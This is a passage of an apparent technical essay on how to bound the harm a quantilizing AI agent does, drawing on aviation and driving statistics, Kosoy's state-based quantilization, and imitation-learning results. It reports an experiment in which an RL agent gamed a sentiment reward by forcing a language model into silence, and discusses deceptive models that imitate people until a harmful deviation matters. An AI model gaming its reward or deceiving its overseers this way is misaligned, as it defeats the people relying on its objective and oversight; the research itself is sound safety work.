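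An agent that deliberately traded out this code would make each trade only twice as likely as it is under the base distribution, but it would make the fatal series 2^1,000,000 times as likely. Anyone who assumed additive costs would wrongly conclude that the agent was at most twice as harmful as the base distribution. A quantilizer that chose the whole series at once, with q = 0.01, would raise the fatal series' probability only from about 10^−301,030 to about 10^−301,028. Taylor conceded that quantilizing each trade independently wouldn't lead to the fatal series either. The example is far-fetched, but it shows that assuming additive costs can hide a danger that a study of single trades would miss.

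Even when costs do add up, summing the expected cost of each stage gives only the expected total. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) proves that two strategies can have identical cost distributions at every stage and still differ in how likely they are to exceed a budget for the whole run. Suppose there are two stages, each costing 0 or 1 with equal probability. If the two costs always match, the total is 0 or 2 with equal probability, and if they always differ, the total is always 1. Both strategies have an expected total of 1, but the first exceeds a budget of 1 half the time and the second never does. If the harm comes from passing a threshold, such as a bank running out of reserves, the designer needs data on whole runs even though the losses add.

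### When one decision changes the next

Decisions often change each other's circumstances. Suppose a plant has ten safety interlocks, and an operator decides in turn whether to disable each one. The base distribution disables each with probability 0.1. The plant fails only if all ten are off, which happens once in ten billion runs under the base distribution. An agent that quantilizes each decision at q = 0.1, with a proxy utility that rewards the time saved by disabling interlocks, disables all ten. The plant then fails every time, so the expected harm is 10^10 times higher. The harm depends on a single state of the plant, but the earlier decisions determine whether the plant reaches that state.

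Multiplying ratios can also exaggerate the danger. Statisticians met this problem when estimating how one policy would perform from records of another, which they do by reweighting each recorded run by how much likelier the new policy makes it. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, describe a ring of states in which one policy usually steps clockwise and another steps counterclockwise equally often. If each goes its preferred way 90% of the time, a counterclockwise step is nine times as likely under the second policy, and a run of ten such steps is about 3.5 billion times as likely. But in the long run both policies visit every state equally often. If the harm depends only on which states the agent occupies, the long-run average cost is the same for both. (Harm that came from moving counterclockwise could still be nine times as great.)

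The run-by-run weights are also very hard to study by simulation. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), an estimate of their variance from 100,000 simulated episodes was lower for 64 steps than for 32, although the true variance must be higher for 64. The runs that contribute most of the variance were too rare to appear in the sample.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, built a version of quantilization around state-visit frequencies. It applies to finite Markov decision processes, which are models with a fixed list of states where the chance of moving to each next state depends only on the current state and action. Each state has a known proxy reward R and a hidden penalty that is never negative. The designer assumes that the average penalty under a base policy is at most κ. Let d_P(s) be the fraction of time that policy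 P spends in state s, counting later times less if the designer discounts the future, and let d_γ(s) be the same fraction for the base policy. Kosoy's *quantilal* policy is the one that maximizes

E_P[R] − κ · max_s d_P(s)/d_γ(s).

This is the trade-off rule with the largest state-visit ratio in place of 1/q, and the derivation is the same, with states in place of actions. Unlike an ordinary quantilizer, the result needn't be the top fraction of some distribution, because the agent has to reach each state through the available moves and so can't divide its time among states in arbitrary proportions.

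In the interlock example, suppose the state records how many decisions remain and which interlocks are off. Capping the largest ratio at 10 would then let an agent disable the first interlock in every run. It could have the first two off together in at most one run in ten, and all ten off in at most one run in a billion. On the ring, an agent could reverse direction without raising any state's long-run frequency.

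Kosoy proved that when the discount shrinks by a constant factor each step, some quantilal policy depends only on the current state, and that an algorithm can compute one in polynomial time. So computing a quantilal policy for a known environment is not qualitatively harder than ordinary optimization. Everitt and colleagues had avoided the multiplying ratios differently, by assuming that their agent could pick one state and stay there, which reduces an endless run to a single choice.

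The weak point of Kosoy's version is the list of states. The penalty has to depend on the current state alone, so the state must record everything about the past that could matter to harm. For the stock trader, the state must include the contents of the file, so each possible million-trade file becomes its own state, and the ratio for the fatal file is again as large as 2^1,000,000. The designer also has to know how the environment works to compute the frequencies, and which states the base policy visits, because the agent must avoid all the others.

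### The quantity to measure

In general, then, κ has to bound the gross harm of a complete run, averaged over policies drawn from the base distribution γ. A policy's gross harm is the amount by which its run is expected to turn out worse than a stated baseline, or zero if it is expected to turn out better. If many copies of the agent act at once and their effects can combine, one run has to include all of them.

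Records show the outcome of each run, which can differ from the expected outcome of the policy behind it. Adding up the losses from bad runs without subtracting the gains from good ones will tend to overstate the base cost, because some of those losses were bad luck under policies that are good on average. Overstating it is safe when setting an upper bound, provided the records cover representative runs and all relevant harms.

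Measuring harm on single decisions is enough only with an argument that total harm is the sum of the harm from each decision and that no decision changes the circumstances of the next. If decisions do affect one another, measuring the average penalty over the states visited is enough only if the states capture everything the harm depends on and the agent limits its state-visit ratios as Kosoy's does. Otherwise, harm has to be measured over whole runs, which are much scarcer than decisions. A million logged decisions, in runs of 10,000, make 100 runs. The base distribution's expected harm is also higher per run than per decision. A harm rate of one in a million per decision can mean one in a hundred per run of that length, and a quantilizer choosing among whole runs at q = 0.01 could then do harm every time.

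## How can the harm rate of human behaviour be bounded?

The most obvious base distribution is the behavior of people who already do the job. In *When to use quantilization*, Carey gives a reason to trust it. People who write an objective may forget some possible failures, but they shouldn't leave out the mistakes they often make. Any failures the objective omits should therefore be rare in their own behavior.

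This is plausible for common mistakes, but it doesn't produce a number. In the office example, one manager in five turns the heating down or shortens its hours, and an owner who has seen this many times might well add a penalty for cold rooms. That would address 0.3 of the base cost of 1.3. The other 1.0 comes from the one manager in a hundred who would switch off the fire alarms, which the owner may never have seen anyone do. If "often" means more than once in a hundred decisions, Carey's reason still allows a harm rate of one in a hundred. With a risk budget of one in ten thousand, the rate would have to be a hundred times lower for even imitation to be acceptable.

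Carey's reason also assumes that people recognize their mistakes and want to avoid them. In the 1840s, doctors in Vienna went from autopsies to deliveries without disinfecting their hands, and many mothers died before Ignaz Semmelweis worked out why. A list of known mistakes would not have included this one. The discussion under Carey's post raises a different problem, which is that all the teachers someone could hire might exploit the metric as far as they can. If an office manager's bonus depends on the electricity bill, the manager has the same incentive as the quantilizer to ignore what the bill leaves out.

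So the designer needs to count harms.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose people make n independent decisions, each with the same probability p of doing harm, and none of them does any. The probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. If p were large, a clean record would be very unlikely, so the designer can rule out every p for which this probability is below some small δ. The largest p that remains is the bound:

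κ = 1 − δ^(1/n) ≈ ln(1/δ)/n.

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, apply the exact version to small medical trials. Up to 31% of patients who start on a certain dose of the cancer drug cisplatin lose some hearing permanently. If seven patients also take a protective treatment and all keep their hearing, researchers can say with 90% confidence that the rate under the treatment is below 31%. (The formula gives 28% for seven patients and 32% for six.)

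At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is almost exactly 3, so the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A bound of one in a million therefore takes 3 million clean trials, or 9.2 million at δ = 0.0001. Raising the confidence adds relatively few trials, because the sample grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, but a bound ten times tighter takes ten times as many. If the record contains one harm, the one-in-a-million bound at 95% confidence takes 4.7 million trials instead of 3 million.

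If a risk budget of one in ten thousand also has to cover δ, the number of clean trials needed is smallest when δ takes about 8% of the budget, and is then about 128,000/q. A designer therefore needs about 128,000 clean trials to justify imitation (q = 1) and nearly 13 million to justify q = 0.01.

### Limits that software engineers ran into

Engineers who build flight-control software have faced the same problem for decades. The usual requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this requirement is reasonable, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. But they show that testing can't establish that software meets it. An observer who starts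 with no opinion about the failure rate and sees a program run for t hours without failing should give even odds that it will run for another t hours without failing. The observer would therefore need to see a billion hours without failure before giving even odds to another billion.

Strong prior beliefs can make up for limited testing, but only if they nearly support the conclusion on their own. In another of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, engineers want even odds of a million failure-free hours but can test for only a thousand. To conclude that the system has those odds, they essentially have to believe it before testing begins.

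Measuring a very low failure rate can still take too long when many copies of a system are tested at once. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testing one copy until it failed would take about 1.14 million years on average. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take about 114 years, and one failure is too few for a reliable estimate.

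Unlike new software, human behavior in some jobs already has a long record. Airlines, for example, operate about 38 million flights a year. Smaller professions can also produce useful data. A thousand people who each make ten similar decisions a day, 250 days a year, make 2.5 million decisions a year, so they would need about five clean years to justify q = 0.01 under the budget above. If the relevant unit is a whole project and each person completes one a year, even imitation needs 128 clean years.

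We can't speed up human behaviour much to measure its harm rate, as we can speed up tests of some software. Butler and Finelli note that software that handles one input a month could reach their target in 16 days of testing, if each input took a tenth of a second to test.

### Using what one already believes

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that 95% confidence in a classical bound means that if the true rate were above the bound, a clean record would occur at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound. Assigning such a probability requires a prior, a probability distribution over the rate chosen before seeing the record.

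Choosing a whole distribution usually means making up details. Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference, which grew out of the work by Bishop and colleagues described earlier. The assessor states only a probability θ that the rate is at or below some ambitious target ε. The method then finds the most pessimistic prior that fits this statement. For a clean record, that prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above the bound κ that the assessor hopes to establish, because clean trials discredit a rate just above κ more slowly than any higher one. After n clean trials, the probability that the rate is within the bound is at least about

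θ / (θ + (1 − θ)·e^(−n(κ − ε))).

Their example is a self-driving car that has to match the safety of American drivers, who had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. Under classical statistics, the car must drive 275 million miles without a death to reach 95% confidence. An assessor who starts out 90% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles, while one who starts out 10% sure needs 476 million.

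A strong prior would reduce the number of trials a quantilizer's designer needs by much less than it would at 95% confidence, because the designer needs higher confidence. Suppose κ is one in a million and the designer is 90% sure that the true rate is a hundred times lower. Reaching 99.99% confidence still takes 7.1 million clean trials, compared with 9.2 million classically, a saving of less than a quarter. At 95% confidence, the same prior cuts the sample by three quarters. The saving is smaller at 99.99% because the evidence has to reduce a 10% doubt to 0.01%.

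The method also requires much more data than the classical one when the record contains harm, as most human records do. Zhao and colleagues calculate how far autonomous cars would have to drive to establish a fatality rate 20% below that of human drivers if 43 fatalities occurred along the way. The classical method gives about 5 billion miles, while theirs, with the 90% prior, gives 79 billion.

The most pessimistic prior for a confidence bound is different from the most pessimistic prior for the expected rate, and Zhao and colleagues show that using one in place of the other gives results that are too optimistic. A cautious designer who uses the expected rate as κ therefore needs the prior that is most pessimistic for the expected rate.

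### Dependent trials and missing harms

All of these formulas assume independent trials. A million mortgages approved during one housing boom are closer to a single trial, because if prices fall, many of the loans fail together. People who had the same training, follow the same manual or read the same news also tend to make the same mistake at the same time.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, study a model in which one failure can make another more likely. They find that a long record without failures can eventually reduce an assessor's confidence in a system, unless the assessor was confident enough to begin with. This happens because an unreliable system whose failures come in bursts also has long periods without failures. As the record grows, an unreliable system with bursts of failures can become a better explanation for it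 than a reliable system with independent failures. In some cases an assessor should be more confident after seeing a few failures than after seeing none, presumably because isolated failures are evidence against bursts.

The record must also include the harm that happened. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm, as well as how many patients it followed and for how long. If each harm independently has only a probability d of getting into the record, the bound becomes

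κ ≈ ln(1/δ)/(d·n).

If an incident-reporting system catches only one harm in twenty, the upper bound on the harm rate is twenty times higher than if it caught every harm, so 3 million decisions without a report bound the rate at one in 50,000. The designer has to know d, the fraction of harms that get reported, to use the formula. For a harm that nobody recognizes, d is 0 and the formula gives no bound.

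Coarse records can also make behaviour look safer than it is. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that can step in when a self-driving car plans something dangerous. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger, and a log that lists only "failures" doesn't distinguish the two. They show that even attempts to use such a log conservatively can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. They also point out that a safe outcome after the car brakes doesn't prove that it needed to brake. Likewise, if a manager overrules a clerk and nothing goes wrong, the record doesn't show whether the clerk's plan was harmful.

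### Two measured records

Airlines and road traffic provide some of the best data on human performance under risk. *International Civil Aviation Organization analysis reveals major priorities for air transport safety* (2026), from ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, covers scheduled commercial flights in 2025. The Bangladesh Monitor's *Fewer air accidents in 2025, fatalities rise on catastrophic crashes* reports that ICAO counted 85 accidents, four of them fatal, in 38 million flights. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 51 accidents, eight of them fatal, in 38.7 million flights.

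The table shows the smallest q that each record would permit with a risk budget of one in ten thousand, half of which is reserved for δ. The calculation treats every event as independent and takes κ from the upper confidence limit, which is well above the measured rate when there are few events.

| Record | Harm counted | Events and exposure | Measured rate | Smallest q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO, 2025 | Fatal accidents | 4 in 38 million flights | 0.11 per million flights | 0.010 |
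| IATA, 2025 | Fatal accidents | 8 in 38.7 million flights | 0.21 per million flights | 0.013 |
| IATA, 2025 | All accidents | 51 in 38.7 million flights | 1.3 per million flights | 0.044 |
| ICAO, 2025 | All accidents | 85 in 38 million flights | 2.2 per million flights | 0.067 |
| US drivers, 2013 | Deaths | About 33,000 in 3 trillion miles | 1.09 per 100 million miles | 0.0002 per mile |

With these values, if everything else held, an agent could draw from the top 1% of what airline crews do on a flight and keep the probability of a fatal accident within one in ten thousand. That limit is nearly a thousand times the rate ICAO measured, and no airline would accept it. With a budget of one in a million per flight, the measured rate would permit q = 0.11 if it were exactly right, but there are far too few data to support that value at the confidence such a budget requires.

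The harm rate depends heavily on how harm is defined. ICAO's rate for all accidents is about twenty times its rate for fatal ones, and the two organizations disagree by a factor of two about the number of fatal accidents, evidently because they count by different rules. Neither rate measures how many people die. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, deaths rose from 296 in 2024 to 387 in 2025 while the fatal accident rate fell by more than half. If the designer measures harm by deaths, most of the harm in 2025 came from a single Air India crash, which caused 260 of them.

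Accident counts can also exclude deliberate harm, the kind that a quantilizer's designer fears most. In March 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew an Airbus into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The airline industry's accident statistics for 2015 exclude this crash because it was a deliberate act of unlawful interference. That exclusion is reasonable for engineers who want to improve aircraft, but a designer who took κ from those statistics would be assuming that pilots never crash on purpose.

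It is also unclear whose behavior these rates measure. Engine failures and storms cause some accidents, so the rates overstate the harm that pilots do. But co-pilots, air traffic controllers and warning systems catch many of a pilot's mistakes before anyone gets hurt, so the rates provide no bound for an agent that takes the pilot's place without these safeguards.

In the road data, the smallest allowable q depends heavily on how much driving the agent quantilizes at once. At a driver's rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, q can be as small as about 0.0002 for a single mile, but it must be at least about 0.002 for a ten-mile trip. For a year of driving, at 12,000 miles, the expected number of deaths is about 0.00013, which exceeds the budget, so no q qualifies.

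Rates also change over time. IATA's director general, Willie Walsh, put the rate of fatal airline accidents at one per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025 (Transportation Today, *Airline accidents drop compared to 2024*). Old data from a field that has improved will overstate κ, which is safe, but it isn't safe to project the improvement forward. Zhao and colleagues warn against doing so for self-driving cars, because a downward trend doesn't guarantee that the latest change was an improvement.

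### The survival argument

The record seems to be much larger for human extinction, the worst harm. Roughly a hundred billion people have lived, and none has ended humanity. If each life counts as a trial, the rule of three puts the probability that a person does so below 3 in 100 billion. With the budget used above, a designer worried only about extinction could quantilize over whole human lives at q = 0.000002.

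The trouble is that nobody could have observed the opposite result. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) analyzed this kind of observer selection in *Anthropic Shadow*, a paper about estimating the risk of natural disasters from the geological past. Suppose a catastrophe has probability P of happening, and observers are still around afterwards with probability Q. Among the histories that contain observers, the fraction with a catastrophe in their past is

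PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

If a catastrophe has probability P = 0.5 and observers survive it with probability Q = 0.1, then 50 of 100 possible histories contain a catastrophe, and observers survive in only five of those. Observers therefore exist in 55 histories, and only 5 of these (9%) contain a catastrophe, although the true probability was 50%. The deadlier the event, the more observers underestimate its probability from their own history. For extinction Q is zero, so every surviving observer sees no such event in the past, whatever P was.

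The zero-event bound works because a record with no harmful events would be unlikely if the harm rate were high. But anyone alive to check the record will find no extinction in it, whatever the extinction rate, so the absence of extinction can't rule out any rate.

Not everyone would take it as given that people exist now. Suppose each life had one chance in a billion of ending humanity. The chance of getting through a hundred billion lives would be about e^(−100), and almost everyone in such worlds would be among the first few billion people to live. Someone who reasons as though they were a random member of everyone who might ever live can therefore treat their late position in history as evidence that the rate is low, but someone who takes present people's existence as given cannot. Philosophers haven't settled which approach is right, so it would be rash to make κ depend on the answer.

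One way to avoid this problem is to look at harms that leave many survivors. If observers survive a catastrophe with probability 0.99, selection distorts its apparent frequency by at most about 1%. But the record of such harms includes several rulers who caused millions of deaths. As a rough illustration, suppose ten rulers have each been responsible for more than a million deaths. That is one in ten billion of all the people who have ever lived, but one in a thousand rulers if 10,000 people have ever ruled a state.

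The gap between those two figures points to a simpler objection to the survival argument, which holds even without observer selection. Almost none of the hundred billion could have ended humanity. The fact that a medieval farmer didn't do so tells us nothing about what he would have done with a nuclear arsenal, so the relevant trials are people who had the means. If 25 leaders have controlled arsenals large enough to threaten human survival, and none has ended humanity, the exact 95% upper confidence bound on the harm rate is 11%, and no q fits any reasonable budget. An AI that could design a pathogen or run thousands of copies of itself would have means closer to those leaders' than to the farmer's.

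### Choosing whose behavior to count

A *reference class* is the group from which one takes a rate. Littlewood and Strigini describe two possible errors in predicting a new product's performance from experience with earlier ones. The sample may misrepresent the population it came from, or the new product may not belong to that population because something important about it is new. More data reduces only the first error. They add that software engineers have no convincing measure of how similar two products are. Quantilizer designers also have no such measure for the situations people face.

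The harm rate for one type of decision can be much higher than the overall rate. Suppose a fraction r of the decisions in a record are of that type, and the overall harm rate is at most κ. All of the harm might come from those decisions, so their harm rate could be as high as κ/r. For example, if one decision in a thousand is made in an unusual situation, an overall rate of one in a million still allows a rate of one in a thousand in those situations.

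This is the quantilizer theorem with r in place of q, and the two factors, 1/r and 1/q, multiply. An agent that people call in only for unusual situations, and that then takes the top 1% of human responses, could do harm at 1,000 × 100 times the rate in the record, which would raise a rate of one in a million to one in ten.

People are much worse at unfamiliar tasks. HEART, a method that J. C. Williams developed in the 1980s and that the British nuclear industry has used to estimate human error, assigns an error probability of 0.0004 to a completely familiar, highly practiced task. It assigns 0.55 to a totally unfamiliar task done at speed, with no real idea of the consequences. These are generic estimates that analysts adjust to the task, and an error at a power plant often does no harm because other barriers stop it. But if every error did harm, even the familiar task would be too risky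 to imitate under a budget of one in ten thousand.

Narrowing the class makes the record more relevant but shorter. Suppose members of the public have done harm 1,000 times in 100 million decisions, a rate of one in 100,000, while a group of carefully vetted experts has done none in 100,000 decisions. The rule of three gives the experts an upper bound of 3 in 100,000, so a designer who compared upper bounds would choose the public. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that conservative bounds can backfire in this way when people use them in later decisions, and recommend a prior that includes everything one knows. Here the prior would include the fact that the experts were chosen for their care and skill.

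But the designer has to be able to defend that prior. Vetting usually tests competence, and some jobs attract people who want to misuse them. Zhao and colleagues calculate what happens when such a belief is less than certain. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles without a death in one city, which is enough in their example to show that it matches human drivers there. It then moves to a second city, where the assessor believes it is at least as safe as in the first:

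- If the assessor is certain, the car needs no further testing.
- If the assessor is 99% sure, it needs 19 million more miles.
- If the assessor is 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, more than the first city took.

More driving in the first city helps only up to a point. After a very long clean record there, the worst case is that the car is nearly perfect in the first city but worse in the second, and more miles in the first city make that explanation more plausible. A designer who moves from the public to experts, or from routine work to emergencies, faces the same kind of doubt. The safest course is to limit the agent to situations that are common in the record and leave everything else to a person.

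That doesn't help with an agent whose abilities are new. An office manager who has been honest for twenty years has shown how they behave with an office manager's powers, while answerable to an owner, an auditor and the police. Nobody has observed how the same manager would behave if they could work a thousand times faster, copy themselves and expect never to get caught.

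## Does a model trained on human data keep the human harm rate?

A quantilizer may need thousands of candidate actions for each decision, more than a person can supply, so its base distribution would usually be a model trained on records of what people did. A bound on the harm people do applies to such a model only if it behaves as they do, and the quantilizer can magnify any difference.

### The imitation gap

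Let H be the distribution of a person's actions. The base distribution γ now belongs to an imitator, a model trained to reproduce H. The *total variation distance* ε between the two is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of actions. If no action costs more than C, the worst the imitator can do is move a probability of ε from harmless actions to actions that cost C, which adds εC to the expected cost. So if κ bounds the person's expected cost, the imitator's is at most κ + εC, and the quantilizer's is at most

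(κ + εC)/q.

Suppose κ is a harm rate (so C = 1) of one in a million, and q is 0.01. With a perfect imitator, the quantilizer does harm at most one time in ten thousand. With ε = 0.001, the limit rises to about one in ten, nearly all of it from the imitator's errors. No q then meets a risk budget of one in ten thousand, because even sampling from the imitator without selection could do harm one time in a thousand. ε must be at most one in a million to keep the quantilizer's limit within twice its value for a perfect imitator.

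The limit is reached only if the imitator's errors are both harmful and high-scoring. Many errors will be nonsense that scores badly on any sensible objective, and the quantilizer will discard those. But the designer doesn't know which errors the imitator makes, and the proxy utility may give the harmful ones high scores.

Errors can also build up over a run. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) reviews a 2010 result by Ross and Bagnell about an imitator that errs with probability ε per action in the situations the person encounters. Over a run of T steps, its expected number of errors is at most T²ε. If ε is one in a million and a run has 1,000 steps, the imitator departs from the person's behavior in at most about one run in a thousand. But it may then face situations the person never faced and keep making mistakes until the end of the run, so the upper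 bound is one expected error per run.

### Why a low prediction loss proves little

Developers train imitators to have a low prediction loss, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the imitator gave to what the person actually did. The loss is measured in nats. Predicting a fair coin toss with a probability of 0.5 for each side gives a loss of 0.69 nats.

Suppose an imitator acts just as the person would 99.9% of the time and otherwise does something no person would do. It gives every human action 0.999 times its true probability, so its loss is higher than a perfect imitator's by −ln(0.999), or about 0.001 nats. The inhuman actions never appear in the human data, so they add no other penalty. But if the inhuman actions rank highest on the proxy utility, they make up 0.001/0.01 = 10% of a 0.01-quantilizer's choices and all of a 0.001-quantilizer's.

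A designer is unlikely to notice the extra 0.001 nats. People are partly unpredictable, so even a perfect imitator has some loss, and nobody knows exactly how much. A measured loss of 2.001 nats could come from a perfect imitator, or from a flawed one imitating slightly more predictable people.

If the designer knew the excess loss L, they would have a bound, because the imitator can give actions no person would take a total probability of at most 1 − e^(−L). For small L this is about L, so a bound of one in a million requires an excess of no more than a millionth of a nat. The excess also adds up over a run. At 0.001 nats per step, a run of 1,000 steps has an excess of 1 nat, which would allow up to 63% of runs to include an action no person would take.

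The excess loss is an example of a *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

KL(P‖R) = Σ P(a)·ln(P(a)/R(a)).

KL(P‖R) is the average of log(P/R) over actions drawn from P. The excess loss is KL(H‖γ), which is large if the imitator neglects things people do. A safety argument requires the imitator to avoid things people don't do, so it depends on the opposite divergence, KL(γ‖H). In the example above, KL(H‖γ) is 0.001 and KL(γ‖H) is infinite.

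Closeness in this sense also isn't transitive, as Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. An agent and a person can each have a tiny KL divergence from an imitator while the agent's divergence from the person is infinite. The proof needs only one action that the person never takes and that the imitator and the agent both take with the same small probability.

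### What an optimizer can find in an imitator

Cohen and colleagues studied reinforcement learning, which trains a model to maximize a reward. Developers of language models often start from a model that imitates human text and limit the trained model's KL divergence from it. A quantilizer obeys a similar but stricter limit. It makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution, so its KL divergence from that distribution is at most ln(1/q), or 4.6 nats for q = 0.01. A KL limit restricts only the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, so some actions can become far more than 1/q times as likely.

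Their main theorem assumes an ideal imitator that uses Solomonoff induction, which no real computer can carry out. The imitator treats every computer program as a possible explanation of the person's behavior. It starts by giving shorter programs more weight, halving the weight for each extra bit of length, and then updates the weights on the data by Bayes' rule.

The proof takes any program that predicts the person well and adds an instruction to come close to maximizing the agent's utility function once event E has occurred. Until E occurs, the two programs make identical predictions, so past data can't favor either one. If the added instruction takes Δ bits, the longer program's weight stays at least 2^(−Δ) times the shorter one's. When E occurs, the imitator must therefore give some probability to the near-optimal policy, even if the person would never follow it. An agent that switches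 to that policy increases its KL divergence from the imitator by roughly Δ bits in total, however long it follows the policy.

Δ is small when the event and the utility function have simple descriptions. More human data helps only as simple events that had never happened before occur, and this process is extremely slow. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions after enormous amounts of driving.

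The theorem is less of a concern for a quantilizer that makes one choice for a whole run. The added instruction has to include code for searching through policies, so Δ is probably at least a hundred bits. The theorem then guarantees the switch a probability of only about 10^(−30), and q = 0.01 would raise this to 10^(−28). An imitator may give the switch a higher probability than the theorem guarantees. But an agent that applies q = 0.01 separately to each of 100 decisions can make a run up to 10^200 times as likely, which is enough to offset a Δ of 664 bits.

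Limiting total variation distance would work much worse than limiting KL divergence. Cohen and colleagues show that an agent under a total variation limit raises the probability only of actions that are optimal for its flawed utility function, even if the base policy copies the person perfectly.

They tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an openly available language model that had only learned to predict text. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, Mixtral wrote the student's, and the agent's reward was another model's score for how positive the student's replies were. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (short pieces of text), and the agent's KL budget for the whole conversation was either 10 or 20 nats.

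With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and silence was easy to maintain once it had started. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the agent to force silence, but it used almost all of it trying, with moderate success. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it chose the original model's over the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time and over the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time.

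A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a density ratio of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations would have a teacher who keeps answering remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. They conclude that the agent was further from the process that produced the data than from the model of that process. This is plausible, but nobody measured how common such transcripts are. Web text includes blank templates and broken transcripts, so some of the silence may have come from the training data rather than from errors in imitating it.

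Cohen and colleagues say that their experiment didn't confirm one step of the theory. The theorem's near-optimal policies are simple because they are optimal, whereas silence is simple for another reason. They also found that, with the same total divergence budget, longer conversations had at least as high a proportion of empty replies as shorter ones, even though the budget per token was smaller. A small divergence per token is therefore no reassurance about a whole run. A budget of 10 nats allows about as much selection as a quantilizer with q = 0.00005 applied once to the whole conversation, or with q = 0.01 applied to just over two separate decisions.

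In a LessWrong discussion of Cohen and colleagues' paper, one reader doubted that imitation is the weak point, arguing that if an agent can tell from past rewards what would earn a reward in a new situation, it can probably also tell what behavior would be normal there. Another disagreed, because people can recognize a cure for malaria even if finding it took steps they would never have taken. A third compared the result to adversarial images, which differ slightly from ordinary ones but fool a classifier, and suggested checking whether a summary of the agent's behavior looks normal, in addition to checking each token. This might catch the silent teacher, but it would miss a harmful plan that reads like an ordinary one.

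### An imitator that asks for help

The εC term would disappear if the imitator never gave an action more probability than the person does. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed an imitator that has this property with high probability. It starts with a list of possible models of the person, each with a prior weight, and at each step it does the following:

1. It updates the weights on what the person has done so far.
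2. It ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and those above it.
3. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of the remaining models gives it.
4. These probabilities add up to less than 1 if the models disagree, and the imitator uses what is left over as the probability of asking the person to choose.

If the person's true policy is among the models it keeps, the lowest probability those models give an action can't exceed the true one. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the true policy stays among them forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight. They also prove that the expected sum of the cubed probabilities of asking for help is finite, so requests for help become rare.

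In the toy example, an employee of a travel agency picks restaurant features for three fussy clients, who quit if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. The imitator's list has 3^12 = 531,441 models of the employee. At one point, the models it had kept gave one combination of features probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44, so it used the lowest, 0.11. Over 20 trials of 32,768 steps each, no client quit, and the imitator asked for help an average of about 487 times per trial, or about 4% of the steps on which a client wanted a restaurant. With α = 10^(−14) and equal starting weights for all the models, the probability of ever dropping the true model was at most about five in a billion.

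In their later paper, Cohen and colleagues show that a KL limit relative to this imitator is at least as strict as the same limit relative to the person. They summarize this as "Don't do anything I mightn't do". Likewise, a quantilizer that gives each action at most 1/q times this imitator's probability also gives it at most 1/q times the person's, so the bound κ/q holds with no term for imitation error. If the caps based on the imitator add up to less than 1, the agent has to leave the remaining cases to the person. The probability of losing the true model becomes part of δ, the chance that the bound is false, so it must fit within the risk budget.

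Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also bound the probability of a bad event over a whole run in which the imitator and the person share the work, but this bound is loose. With the toy example's numbers, it drops below 1 only for events whose probability under the person alone is less than about e^(−6 × 10^19). The useful result for a quantilizer is therefore the comparison of probabilities at each step.

That comparison depends on the person's exact policy being on the list. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede that this is infeasible in many settings, because no computational model will match a person perfectly. The designer also needs to estimate the prior weight w to choose α, and the three say they can offer no general guidance on how to do so. If α is too large, the true model may drop out, and if it is too small, the imitator keeps querying the person for help.

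Alignment researchers debated the design in the comments on Cohen's post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021). Paul Christiano worried about models that copy the person perfectly until a harmful mistake would matter. The imitator might have to ask for help once for every such model that outweighs the true one, and he thought it quite possible that harmful models outweigh it by a factor of 2^100 or more. Cohen replied that a deceptive model has to predict what the person would do and also determine when to deviate, so the part that predicts the person should be simpler than the whole. Christiano answered that part of a program can be more complex than the whole, since a short program can generate a long one and then run it.

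Vanessa Kosoy sketched a version that asks for help less often. When choosing between two actions, it asks only if the weights behind them are so close that harmful models could have decided the choice. Christiano agreed that this settles the number of queries in simple cases, but the method still needs a limit on how much the harmful models weigh compared with the true one.

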